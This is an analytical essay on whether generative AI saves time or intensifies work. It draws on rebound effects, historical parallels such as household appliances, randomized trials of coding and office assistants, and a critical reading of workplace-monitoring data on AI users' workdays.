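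Rebound occurs when people do more of something because it has become cheaper or quicker. Its size depends on whether useful work is waiting. A payroll clerk who can run the monthly payroll in half the time still runs it once a month. But a software team usually has a long list of unfinished features and repairs, and a task that wasn't worth doing when it took four hours may be worth doing when it takes two. A large rebound is therefore more likely at a technology company than in many other workplaces.

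In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes expected technology to largely free people from work within a century, as Jennifer Jordan notes in The Straits Times' *Why AI’s gains could come with a burnout cost* (2026). Jordan argues that many employers instead respond to higher productivity by raising their expectations.

### When a colleague has to check the extra work

In an invented example, a product manager does 10 tasks a week at 4 hours each. With AI she does 16 at 2 hours each, but an engineer spends 1.5 hours reviewing each of the 6 extra tasks. The last column shows the result if she fills her free time with 4 more tasks of the same kind.

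| | Before AI | With AI | With AI and a full week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| Product manager's hours | 40 | 32 | 40 |
| Engineer's extra hours | 0 | 9 | 15 |
| Team's hours | 40 | 41 | 55 |

With 16 tasks, the product manager saves eight hours and the engineer loses nine, so the team loses an hour overall. A survey of product managers alone would show that AI had cut their work by a fifth. The team would break even if each review took ten minutes less, or an hour and 20 minutes, and would save time if reviews were any shorter.

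The extra hour may still be worthwhile, because the team now spends about 2.6 hours per finished task instead of 4. That depends on whether the six extra tasks were worth doing, and the person who chooses them doesn't review the work. Xu and colleagues mention an extreme case. In January 2026, the open-source project cURL stopped paying people who reported security flaws, after a flood of AI-generated reports took up reviewers' attention without producing anything useful.

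A team can fall behind even if the number of tasks stays the same. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, modeled a team whose tasks arrive at random and wait for somebody's attention. In their model, an AI draft costs people almost no time, but a person has to check it, and some errors get past the check and come back as rework. AI reduces the demand on the team only if

review time + (chance of a missed error × rework time) < time to do the task by hand.

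The time the AI takes to write the draft does not appear in this condition. The average wait before someone starts on a task also depends on how much the tasks vary. For a team that supplies one hour of attention per hour, the formula is

W = λq / (2(1 − λm)),

where λ is the number of tasks arriving per hour, m is the average human time per task in hours, and q is the average of the squared times. Squaring gives a few very long tasks a large effect on the queue.

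Suppose a task arrives every 80 minutes on average and takes exactly an hour by hand. With AI, each task takes 20 minutes to check, but one in ten needs five more hours of rework. The average human time per task falls from 60 to 50 minutes, yet the average wait rises from 90 minutes to almost three hours. If tasks arrived every 55 minutes instead, a team working by hand would fall further behind over time, while a team with AI could just keep up. So the same tool can help an overloaded team but slow down one with time to spare.

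Bartolucci and Vivo also show that busy reviewers have good reason to check fewer drafts, because every check delays everything else in the queue. But a missed error does the most damage when reviewers are busy. Engineers told Newman and colleagues that they now reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and they may have been accepting a greater risk of missed errors to avoid these delays.

### Washing machines and rising standards

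Housework is a well-known case of labor-saving machines that did not shorten the work. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan explored why in *More Work for Mother* (1985, first published in 1983) and gave many of the figures in "Less Work For Mother?", a 1987 article in *Invention & Technology*. Time studies from the early twentieth century found that the average American housewife did 50 to 60 hours of housework a week, and much larger surveys found the same half a century later. The early studies were small and defined housework in different ways, so the match is less exact than it looks.

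Laundry took 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964. By the 1980s, the average housewife washed roughly ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had. These figures cover somewhat different periods, but the extra washing evidently took up nearly all the time that faster washing saved.

Cowan gives two reasons. The first is that standards rose. Families vacuumed rugs every week instead of beating them twice a year, and teenagers began changing their underwear every day. The second is that housewives took over work that other people had done. The electric washer put laundresses and commercial laundries out of business, and the car replaced the delivery man. Women spent less than two hours a week on the road and in shops in the 1920s, and about a full working day a week in the 1970s.

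In task expansion, a designer who writes code with AI resembles a housewife who does the laundry she used to send out. Cowan notes that families preferred to buy a machine once rather than keep paying for a service, partly because the housewife's labor was unpaid. A company faces a similar temptation because hiring an engineer adds a salary, while giving a salaried designer an extra task appears to cost nothing. But unlike the laundress, who lost the work altogether, the company's engineers still had to repair what their colleagues produced.

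Housewives with full-time jobs spent about 35 hours a week on housework. They had similar machines and presumably similar standards of cleanliness, but less time. The appliances made higher standards possible without forcing anyone to meet them, and a firm commitment such as a job could reduce the hours spent on housework. Cowan also stresses that the machines removed much of the physical drudgery, so the same hours of housework were less strenuous.

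### The autonomy paradox

The housework example shows how the amount of work can grow, but not why people come to feel pressure from a tool they chose freely. In *The Autonomy Paradox*, Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates (2013) studied professionals who used mobile email devices. Checking messages anywhere gave each person flexibility and peace of mind. But because so many of them did it, they came to expect one another to be available, and their individual choices made it harder for everyone to disconnect.

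The same researchers had described the early signs in *CrackBerries*, based on 69 interviews, mainly at a venture capital firm and a law firm. Users said the devices relieved stress and gave them more control over their work. They also expected others to read their messages within hours, and felt growing pressure to be connected and responsive themselves. They thought this pressure had nothing to do with their own use of the devices.

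That finding may explain why Ranganathan and Ye quote no worker who says expectations rose because people saw how fast their colleagues were working. If people tend not to notice their own part in raising expectations, few would mention it in an interview. This makes the researchers' explanation more plausible, but it can't replace evidence from the company itself.

The comparison with email works less well for prompts sent at lunch. An email sent at ten in the evening shows a colleague that the sender is working and may leave that colleague feeling obliged to reply. A worker can keep an AI system waiting without bothering anyone, and colleagues don't see the prompt. They do see a finished prototype the next morning. AI would therefore be more likely to raise expectations about output than about availability.

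The phones did not have this effect everywhere. *Avoiding the trap of constant connectivity*, a three-year study of a footwear manufacturer, compared two occupational groups with mobile email. The group whose members assumed that people would use it in different ways avoided constant connectivity, while members of the group that assumed everyone would use it alike lost personal time. Similarly, a team may keep heavy AI use from becoming the norm if it treats such use as one person's habit.

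### Technology that makes rest more costly

In *Why Has Work Effort Become More Intense?* (2002), the economist Francis Green argues that many workplace technologies are "effort-biased", meaning that they raise the output of people who work hard more than that of people who don't. One way is by making it possible to fill gaps in the working day. In a call center, for example, the next call arrives as soon as the last one ends. Laptops and mobile phones similarly made time on trains and at home more productive for anyone willing to work there.

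Generative AI fits this description well. Someone waiting a minute for a file to load could once get little done in that time. Now she can use that minute to start an agent on a task that would take her an hour, so she gives up more output by resting than she used to. This could explain why people at the company prompted AI during short pauses and revived old tasks to run in the background. In Green's examples, though, managers usually close the gaps by controlling the flow of work, while the workers Ye observed closed them on their own initiative.

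Green tested his argument with a 1998 survey that asked managers at 1,934 British workplaces how hard people worked compared with five years earlier. The predicted share reporting a large increase in effort was 40 percent in workplaces with fewer than 100 workers and 44 percent in larger ones. When he recalculated the shares as if no workplace had introduced new technology, reorganized work or made it easier to move staff between tasks, they fell to 23 and 26 percent. Moving staff between tasks was especially important, which is a further parallel with designers who write code.

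These estimates rest on opinions about the past. Where Green could compare managers' answers with those of worker representatives at the same workplace, the two agreed only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement. Diaries are a useful check because people record what they do during the day. *Work Effort in the UK* (2022) uses four decades of diaries and finds that on-the-job leisure became less frequent, especially in occupations with many routine tasks.

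Similar technology had different effects in different countries. In *The intensification of work in Europe*, Green and McIntosh found that effort was higher in jobs that used computers more often. But effort rose fastest in Britain and hardly at all in western Germany, Denmark and Greece. It also rose faster where union membership had declined most. Pay bargaining and working-time rules may therefore matter as much as the tools.

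### The case that intensification will pass

Much of the extra work at the company seems to come from people still learning. A designer's first pull request is likely to need more fixes than her twentieth. Engineers who coach colleagues now could save themselves time later. People also experiment more while a tool is new, and will drop some experiments once they learn which are worth the effort. If a company then assigns code review properly, gives designers a safe place to test their changes and stops asking for work nobody uses, the overload could disappear even with people using AI as much as before.

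The economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described a general version of this argument, the productivity J-curve, in 2021. A major new technology raises productivity only after companies have retrained people and redesigned their processes. Companies spend time and money on those changes first, so measured productivity dips before it rises. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) places AI-assisted software development at the bottom of the curve, because companies have adopted the tools faster than they have learned to specify and verify the work.

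*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found such a curve in US manufacturing, using Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021. Companies that adopted AI lost productivity at first, and their stocks of unfinished goods grew. Half-finished pull requests are a fair office equivalent. Over time, early adopters that survived the losses grew faster on average. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "requires systemic change", which causes friction, especially in established firms.

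The manufacturing evidence is a limited guide to the Berkeley case because it concerns industrial AI rather than chatbots and coding agents, and measures productivity rather than effort. A company can become more productive while its staff still have too much work. McElheran and colleagues also found that companies adopting AI cut staff, which could leave the remaining workers with more to do.

The length of the adjustment is uncertain too. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) assumes that costs come mainly in the first 12 to 18 months and benefits over 24 to 42 months, but it notes that the lag for major technologies can last 20 to 30 years. Unless people who attribute overwork to the adjustment commit to an end date, they can explain any amount of continued overwork as part of it.

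### The second and third year of use

None of the older research made forecasts about generative AI, but each explanation implies something about what should happen as its use continues.

| Explanation | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound and rising standards | Output grows and hours barely fall | The higher output has become the normal standard |
| Shared expectations | People who want to slow down find it difficult | Pressure persists, except in teams that accept different habits |
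| Effort-biased technology | Pauses shrink further as the tools improve | Pauses stay short unless someone protects them |
| Passing cost of adjustment | Repair and coaching decline as people learn and roles change | Most of the extra load is gone, leaving more output or more free time |

These explanations can be right about different parts of the work. Repair and coaching are the most likely to decline, because the company and its engineers both benefit from reducing them. Work during breaks is less likely to go away by itself, because it adds no cost to the employer's accounts and better tools make it more rewarding. Ranganathan and Ye do not say when the company bought its subscriptions, so the eight months they studied could already include part of the second year after the purchase.

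*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The company met the goal in the tenth month. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer doubled.

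The company adapted quickly, as supporters of the transition view would expect. The share of pull requests reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 percent, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent. Developers did not have to undo merged changes more often. But reviewers coped partly by looking less closely. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

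Developers also worked somewhat more. Their active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. He and colleagues estimate that the extra days account for at most a fifth of the increase in output. They did not measure strain. The company had also set a public target, so the results do not show what would happen where people use AI purely by choice.

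British surveys cover a much longer period. Green reports that effort rose from 1992 to 1997 and then held steady until 2001. In *Work Intensification in Britain*, Felstead, Gallie and colleagues report that it rose again from 2006. In *Work Intensity in Britain*, Green, Felstead and colleagues report that 31 percent of workers in 2017 had jobs that required working at very high speed most or all of the time, up 4 percentage points from 2012. Green, Felstead and colleagues (2022) could account for about half of the increase between 2001 and 2017 with effort-biased changes in technology and organization, growing demands to learn new things, and the rise of self-employment.

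Effort in Britain therefore rose in steps, with a plateau in between. The plateau is a poor fit for a cycle that never stops, but effort did not fall back during it, so a temporary increase is a poor fit too. The surveys cover a whole economy and many technologies, so effort at one company with one new tool could still change differently.

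## What controlled experiments show

Ranganathan and Ye could not tell how much of the extra work came from AI and how much from a busy year or an unusually ambitious staff. Trials that randomly assign an AI tool can separate these causes, because a busy year or an ambitious staff affects the people with and without the tool about equally. Any later difference between the two groups that is too large to be chance must come from the tool.

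### Less email, unchanged meetings

The largest of these trials, reported in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), followed 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms. Between September 2023 and October 2024, the firms gave about half of the workers Microsoft 365 Copilot, which could summarize email threads, draft replies and documents, and take notes in video meetings. The researchers, most of whom work for Microsoft, used activity logs from at least four months before the rollout and up to 24 weeks after it.

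| Hours per week, except the last row | Average before | Effect of being offered Copilot | Estimated effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside usual working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Video meetings | 5.2 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Writing in Word | 1.6 | no clear change | no clear change |
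| Documents completed per week | 0.76 | no clear change | no clear change |

The third column gives the intention-to-treat estimates, which include everyone the firms offered Copilot, whether or not they used it. One in ten people with access never opened it, and the average person used it in 41 percent of weeks.

The last column shows the estimated effect of regular use, calculated by scaling up the intention-to-treat figure. Dillon and colleagues defined regular users as people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks. The two email figures imply that the offer raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points, since 1.29 hours divided by 0.36 is about 3.6 hours. The 3.6-hour estimate is too high if occasional users also saved time, because the calculation attributes the whole saving to regular use.

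In an earlier version covering 6,000 workers, Dillon and colleagues estimated that people who used the tool saved 3 hours, or 25 percent. The newer estimate is 3.6 hours, or 31 percent. The intention-to-treat estimate changed only from 1.4 to 1.3 hours and is safer to quote.

People replied to about as many email conversations as before, but in less time. It is less clear what they did with the time they saved. The researchers call the blocks without email "concentration time", but these could include half an hour spent talking to a colleague or staring out of the window. The logs covered only email, Teams meetings and Word, so time spent on spreadsheets would look the same as time spent on a walk or at home with the family.

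Time spent on after-hours email fell by 18 minutes a week among everyone offered Copilot, and by an estimated 50 minutes among regular users. Ranganathan and Ye, by contrast, saw evening work increase. The two findings may not conflict, because the email measure would have missed any evening work done with a chatbot.

Meetings did not get shorter, even though Teams was where people used Copilot most. The estimate is precise enough to rule out an average saving of more than about a minute a week. Dillon and colleagues consider two explanations. People might have done more in meetings because the meetings were better (a rebound), or one person with a new tool might be unable to shorten a meeting without others' agreement. They favor the second because people mainly changed habits they could change on their own. In the companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), the researchers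 thought people were as likely to move more work into meetings as to clear their schedules.

The experiment may have missed an increase in completed documents. Fewer than half of the participants used Word enough to be included in the result, and the estimate is compatible with an increase of up to about 10 percent. The companion report found that people with Copilot created modestly more documents.

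AI increased output more clearly among programmers. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three randomized trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Access to an AI assistant that suggests code raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 46 percent. If the developers worked the same hours, each task took about a fifth less time and they spent all the time saved on more tasks. The count could also have risen because developers split the same work into smaller tasks.

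### Doing another occupation's work

Random assignment can also test whether AI lets people work outside their own field, as the designers who wrote code did. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in the journal Organization Science, describes one-day online workshops held between May and July 2024 with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. Participants developed ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair of one commercial and one research and development specialist, with or without an assistant built on GPT-4.

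Expert evaluators scored the proposals for quality without knowing which had involved AI. People working alone with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than people working alone without it, which would put an average proposal above about 64 percent of those from the unaided group. Pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than unaided individuals, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. Once AI was available, adding a second person barely raised the average score. A company could use that result to free up half of its employees' time or to demand twice as many proposals.

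Research and development staff working without AI leaned towards technical solutions and commercial staff towards commercial ones, but both groups produced more balanced proposals when they used AI. This is good evidence that AI can cause people to work across occupational lines, which fieldwork could only suggest.

But a proposal is much easier to finish than a working product, and nobody at the workshop had to build anything or repair what a colleague had built. AI also made the proposals considerably longer. This didn't disadvantage the participants because the evaluators had no time limit, but in an ordinary work week somebody has to find time to read the extra text.

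Participants with AI reported a more positive change in their emotions during the task than people working alone without it. They felt more enthusiastic and energetic, and less anxious and frustrated. This fits the momentum people described to Ye when they talked about single moments of working with AI. A one-day workshop could not show whether the same people would feel stretched after several months.

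Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, examined how far outsiders can get with a specialist's task in an experiment at IG, a British financial technology company. As the researchers explain in Fortune (2026), they recruited web analysts who regularly write articles for the company's site, marketing specialists who do related work, and data scientists and software developers whose jobs don't involve writing articles. Everyone planned an article, including its structure and key points, and then wrote it. Only some had the company's AI tools.

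Marketers with AI nearly matched the regular writers at developing ideas, according to Business Report's *The ‘AI wall’ is real, and it’s limiting what workers can do*. Expertise still mattered in the writing itself, and the people furthest from the field gained little. The researchers' "wall" is the point beyond which AI can't make up for what a person doesn't know.

In both experiments, AI helped most near the beginning of a task. At Procter & Gamble it improved people's ideas rather than their ability to choose among them, and at IG it helped more with planning an article than with writing it. If software works the same way, a designer could use AI to start a change without knowing enough to finish it. People would then start many more projects than they could complete, which would explain why engineers at the company Ranganathan and Ye studied kept inheriting half-finished pull requests.

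Vendraminelli concludes more broadly, in an article reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, that "no technology can substitute for" expertise. An experiment with one company's tools and one kind of article can't support that conclusion. The wall depends on the tool as well as the person, and better tools may already have moved it.

### Felt speed and measured speed

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run in the first half of 2025 by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task.

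AI made the programmers' tasks take 19 percent longer, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. They had expected it to shorten the tasks by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20 percent.

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, these figures correspond to a forecast of 76 minutes with AI, a perceived time of 80 minutes and an actual time of 119. A programmer who trusted the perceived time might promise five such tasks in a day, expecting them to take 400 minutes, but they would take 595, more than three hours longer. People can therefore overload themselves by making promises based on a gain in speed that they only imagine.

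The trial overlapped with the first months of Ranganathan and Ye's fieldwork, so some of the engineers they met may have felt faster than they were. If so, the extra time in their long days could have gone into handling AI rather than into additional tasks. But Becker and colleagues chose people who knew their code extremely well, in projects with strict quality standards, where AI had little to add. Their result may not apply to a designer who can't program, and so couldn't do the same job faster by hand.

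METR's second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, did not reproduce the slowdown. According to METR (2026), AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18 percent for the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial, with an interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. For the 47 newcomers, the estimate was a 4 percent reduction, with an interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. Because both intervals include zero, AI may have had no effect on task time in either group.

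METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI would have helped most were missing from the study. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand, and one participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

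A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated the speedup at 6 percent overall and 12 percent for tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The programmers evidently had some sense of which tasks AI would speed up, even if they were bad at guessing by how much.

Ranganathan and Ye describe a cycle in which people rely more on AI as their work speeds up, but they give no example of this. METR's recruitment problems come close to providing one. Some volunteers turned down METR's offer even though they could choose their own tasks and be paid for them. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The volunteers who declined may simply have come to enjoy working with AI, which would be a more pleasant kind of reliance than the cycle implies.

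Multitasking also made tasks harder to time. Some programmers worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and then found it hard to say how long either task had taken. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), many were running agents on several tasks at once. Both METR trials measured time per task, which has no obvious meaning for someone with three tasks open, though the total length of the working day is still meaningful.

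In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents typically thought AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. If both answers were right and their hours had not changed, the average task would have become at least a third less valuable. Rebound would produce this pattern, because people would take on tasks that had not been worth the effort before. METR's own staff, who know how wrong such impressions can be, gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group. The estimates may well be too high, but the difference between speed and value is plausible.

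### How demanding the work feels

Saving time does not necessarily make work easier. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI*, Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich (2025) studied 22 employees of the software company SAP in California over four days. On the first and last days, each person did six short programming and office tasks in a meeting room. Half of them had no AI for the first set, and everyone had GitHub Copilot for the second. After each task, they rated its mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, among other things, on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire.

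People who used only Copilot's automatic code suggestions, or only its chat window, finished faster than without AI and rated the workload lower. People who used both on the same task neither finished faster nor rated the workload lower. Tasks with up to six chat prompts took less time than the average task without AI, while tasks with more prompts mostly took longer.

The participants chose how to use Copilot themselves, so the study doesn't show that programmers should stick to one way of using it. Someone who gets a useful suggestion straight away has no reason to open the chat window, whereas someone who is stuck will try everything. Difficult tasks could therefore have led people to mix modes, rather than mixing modes making the tasks harder. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues suggest that switching between modes interrupts people's thinking. This is plausible, but testing it would require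 a trial that assigned the modes at random.

On the two days in between and during the rest of their normal work, participants logged 445 tasks, 120 of which involved AI. They rated the tasks with AI as more mentally demanding and more productive. People may save AI for harder tasks, so these ratings don't prove that AI raised the demand. Similarly, many workers told Ye that they felt productive and stretched at the same time. In the meeting room, participants did one small task after another and watched a relaxation video in between, whereas ordinary work has interruptions, unfinished tasks and few such breaks.

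### How AI can save time and still intensify work

The type of tool accounts for part of the difference between the email trial and the fieldwork. Copilot in 2023 and 2024 mostly helped with correspondence, and people who finish their email sooner rarely look for more to answer. The staff Ye observed in 2025 had tools that could write software, and a software company has many things it wants to build. Cui and colleagues' programmers, who completed more tasks even with an early assistant, fall between the email users and the staff Ye observed.

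The number of colleagues with AI matters too. In Dillon and colleagues' trial, the typical participant with Copilot had one close coworker who also had it, so hardly anyone could have seen half the office produce prototypes in an afternoon or spent the day repairing them. The researchers found no clear difference in teams where more people had Copilot, but even in those teams an average of only 37 percent of close coworkers had it.

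A trial inside one office can also miss pressure that everyone there feels. Suppose AI saves each user an hour a week, but seeing what the users produce leads everyone in the office to work two hours longer. The users now work one hour more than before, and the others two. Comparing the groups would correctly show that AI saves its users an hour, but not that the whole office works longer because of it. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because AI also affects the hours of the people who don't have it.

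Some experimental evidence suggests that one person's use of AI affects colleagues. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, draws on a field experiment that an earlier version, *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, describes as randomized. The researchers expected people who adopted AI to have more time for collaboration and to become more useful sources of knowledge for others. More exchange between colleagues can be beneficial, but answering questions takes time, as the engineers who coached vibe-coding colleagues found.

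The length of the studies probably explains less. Dillon and colleagues followed people for up to six months, and Ranganathan and Ye for eight. The time saved on email appeared in the first month and lasted throughout the trial, with no sign of fading. Shared expectations could still take longer to form than a habit of summarizing email, especially when most of the office has only just heard of the tool.

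These differences make the findings compatible, but they don't settle every disagreement. Dillon and colleagues concluded that workers did not take on new responsibilities, whereas task expansion was one of the most prominent changes Ranganathan and Ye saw. The Procter & Gamble experiment shows that people can do work from another field when asked to in a workshop, but it didn't measure how often they do so unprompted. A better AI assistant may be enough to cause task expansion, or it may depend on a company allowing, for example, designers to edit code.

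The findings about evenings are harder to reconcile. Dillon and colleagues measured less email after hours but did not record prompting. Ranganathan and Ye saw prompting spreading into the same hours but did not measure how long it took. Both findings could be true of the same person, who might have replaced twenty minutes of email with five minutes of prompting and been better off, or with an hour of it and been worse off.

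## What records of computer activity show

Monitoring software can capture some of the evening work that email logs miss, because it records the use of any application on a work computer at any hour. ActivTrak, which sells such software to employers, published several analyses of AI use in 2026. They cover far more people than the Berkeley fieldwork, but they partly contradict one another.

### How monitoring software infers work

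Monitoring software records which application or website a person is using and for how long. It usually treats the computer as idle once nobody has touched the keyboard or mouse for a few minutes. ActivTrak (2026) counts time in work-related applications as "productive time", uses "workday" to mean the workday span, and defines "focus time" as work on a single task without interruptions or shifts of attention.

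Software that tracks computer activity counts an hour spent on a pointless spreadsheet as productive. An engineer who works out a design on paper, advises a colleague in the corridor or takes a customer's call on her phone leaves no record, so the data don't distinguish her from someone at lunch. If her company moves its phone calls to a video application, the software will record more work even though she is doing the same amount.

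The company's measure of burnout has a similar weakness. ActivTrak considers employees at risk if they spend more than 75 percent of their time "overutilized", meaning that their productive hours exceed their employer's daily goal by more than a certain margin. The software doesn't measure exhaustion. Someone who handles twice as many tasks in the same hours would still count as healthy, so this measure could easily miss the kind of intensification that Ranganathan and Ye describe.

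ActivTrak also has a commercial interest in the subject. In its March 2026 report, the company concludes that most companies can't see how AI is changing work, which is the problem its product is meant to solve. This is a reason to check the figures against each other, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### Email before and after AI

The March report compares the computer activity of 10,584 people at 376 companies during the 180 days before they adopted AI and the 180 days after. Time spent on email rose by 104 percent, on chat and messaging by 145 percent, and in business management tools by 94 percent. Time did not fall in any category, and the increases ranged from 27 to 346 percent, according to ActivTrak's *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026). Burleigh (2026), in *AI promised supreme productivity, but it’s actually straining workloads for employees*, presented the increases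 as time that AI had added to people's tasks.

The same report's figures for the wider workforce look quite different. They cover 163,638 employees at 1,111 organizations between 2023 and 2025, when the share using AI rose from 53 to 80 percent.

| Whole workforce | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Workday span | 8 h 53 min | 8 h 44 min |
| Productive time per day | 6 h 17 min | 6 h 36 min |
| Productive time as a share of the span | 71% | 76% |

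The span of the workday shrank by 2 percent while productive time grew by 5 percent, so the day became somewhat denser. The share of employees at risk of burnout fell by 22 percent, to 5 percent. The denser day fits the Berkeley account better than the doubled email does, but these figures are averages for all employees, and much else about office work changed in those years.

AI is unlikely to have doubled the time workers spend on email. The office workers in Dillon and colleagues' trial spent 11.7 hours a week on email before they had Copilot, and doubling that would have taken up more than half of a 40-hour week. Being offered Copilot reduced their email time. In Scott Counts' study of Microsoft's office software, which had a comparison group, even frequent AI users increased their communication by only about 7 percent. AI tools took up 0.8 percent of working hours across ActivTrak's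 workforce in 2025, or about four minutes a day.

The figures are also inconsistent. If time in every category of work had risen by at least 27 percent, total working time would have risen by at least as much. For someone with 6 hours and 17 minutes of productive time, that is an extra hour and 42 minutes a day. But in a later ActivTrak analysis, AI users had only 17 minutes more productive time than non-users. In the March report, the adopters' collaboration time, which includes chat by the report's own definition, rose by just 5 percent. Collaboration time across the whole workforce grew by 34 percent in two years, or roughly 8 percent every six months, so the adopters' increase was no larger than the general trend.

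ActivTrak does not explain how it calculated the percentages, and averaging each person's percentage change could produce a result like this. Suppose one employee goes from 5 minutes of email a day to 20 and another goes from 60 to 45. Their changes of +300 and −25 percent average to +138 percent, although together they still spend 65 minutes a day on email.

Incomplete records are another possible explanation. If ActivTrak compared total time in the 180 days before and after AI adoption, an employee who joined the company 90 days before adopting AI would have only 90 days of email in the first total and 180 in the second. Her email time would appear to double even if her workday hadn't changed. A similar error would occur if her employer installed the monitoring software partway through the first period.

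Some of the increase may be real but have causes other than AI. People who move into a management job often get more email and a new AI subscription at about the same time. A company that buys an AI assistant may also be moving more of its work into applications that the software tracks. The choice of sample could matter too, because the 10,584 people are about 8 percent of the AI users in the data, and ActivTrak doesn't say how it selected them. Its comment that "high-performing employees are adopting" AI suggests that they were not typical. A comparison with similar colleagues who adopted AI later would have accounted for much of this, but the report doesn't include one.

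### Where the 90 minutes come from

ActivTrak released *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026) on 29 October 2026. It covers 9,140 office workers at 467 companies between 1 April and 25 September. Non-users had an average workday span of 7.6 hours, while the averages for AI users ranged from 8.4 to 9.1 hours, depending on how much they used AI. The title's 90 minutes is the gap between non-users and the group of AI users with the longest average span. For the group with the shortest, the gap was 48 minutes.

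A span includes pauses, so a single prompt sent an hour and a half after the end of work could lengthen it by that much. In *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*, Wilkins (2026) nevertheless called the figures an "average active workday" and attributed the whole range, 8.4 to 9.1 hours, to heavy users.

ActivTrak defined heavy users as people who spent more than 45 minutes a day in AI tools, across at least five sessions. According to Tech Times UK, heavy users worked 18 minutes more outside scheduled hours than non-users, but the share of the workday that fell outside those hours was almost the same, at 32.3 percent for heavy users and 31.9 percent for non-users.

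If these are shares of the span, the heavy users' day lasted about 8.4 hours. Non-users had 31.9 percent of 7.6 hours outside their schedule, or about 145 minutes. Heavy users had 18 minutes more, or about 163 minutes, which is 32.3 percent of 8.4 hours. The heaviest users would then have had the shortest days of all AI users, and the 90-minute gap would apply to people who used AI less. That would count against the idea that AI lengthens the day, because more use should then go with a longer day.

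Heavy AI users had longer days overall, but about the same proportion of their work fell outside scheduled hours, so AI use did not go with a shift of work into the evening. Even people who never used AI did almost a third of their work outside those hours, which is odd. The schedules in the software may not match the hours people had agreed to work, in which case work done on a normal afternoon could be counted as "after hours".

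### Focus and switching

Uninterrupted focus sessions averaged 37.8 minutes for heavy users and 48.2 minutes for light users, who spent less than ten minutes a day in AI tools. Heavy users switched between applications 1.1 times an hour, compared with 0.95 times for non-users, a 15 percent difference that amounts to only about one extra switch per working day.

Part of both differences may come from the way the software counts. A programmer who switches to a chatbot in a separate window to ask about the function she is writing hasn't changed tasks, but the software may record an interruption. People whose AI was built into their main application switched 0.6 times an hour, while those who used AI in a browser switched between 1.7 and 4.2 times. ActivTrak's March report contains a more useful comparison over time, in which AI users' daily focus time fell by 9 percent while non-users' hardly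 changed. But the people who took up AI may have been the ones whose jobs were becoming more fragmented anyway.

In the March report, the average focus session is 13 minutes. The sessions of 38 or 48 minutes a few months later must reflect a different definition or a very different group of people, so the two sets of figures can't show whether focus is getting better or worse.

### Longer days for AI users, or more AI for people with long days

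Gabriela Mauch, who heads ActivTrak's research division, said the October data show that AI "contributes to longer workdays". But the analysis compares different people over the same months, so longer workdays could instead lead people to use AI. Gil (2026), in *AI Users Are Working Up to 90 Minutes Longer Every Day*, listed this possibility along with two others: AI could encourage people to take on more work, and sorting through poor AI output could take time.

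People with too much to do have the most reason to try a tool meant to save time. Long days are also more likely to meet the definition of heavy use, because five sessions and 45 minutes of AI use fit more easily into nine hours than into four.

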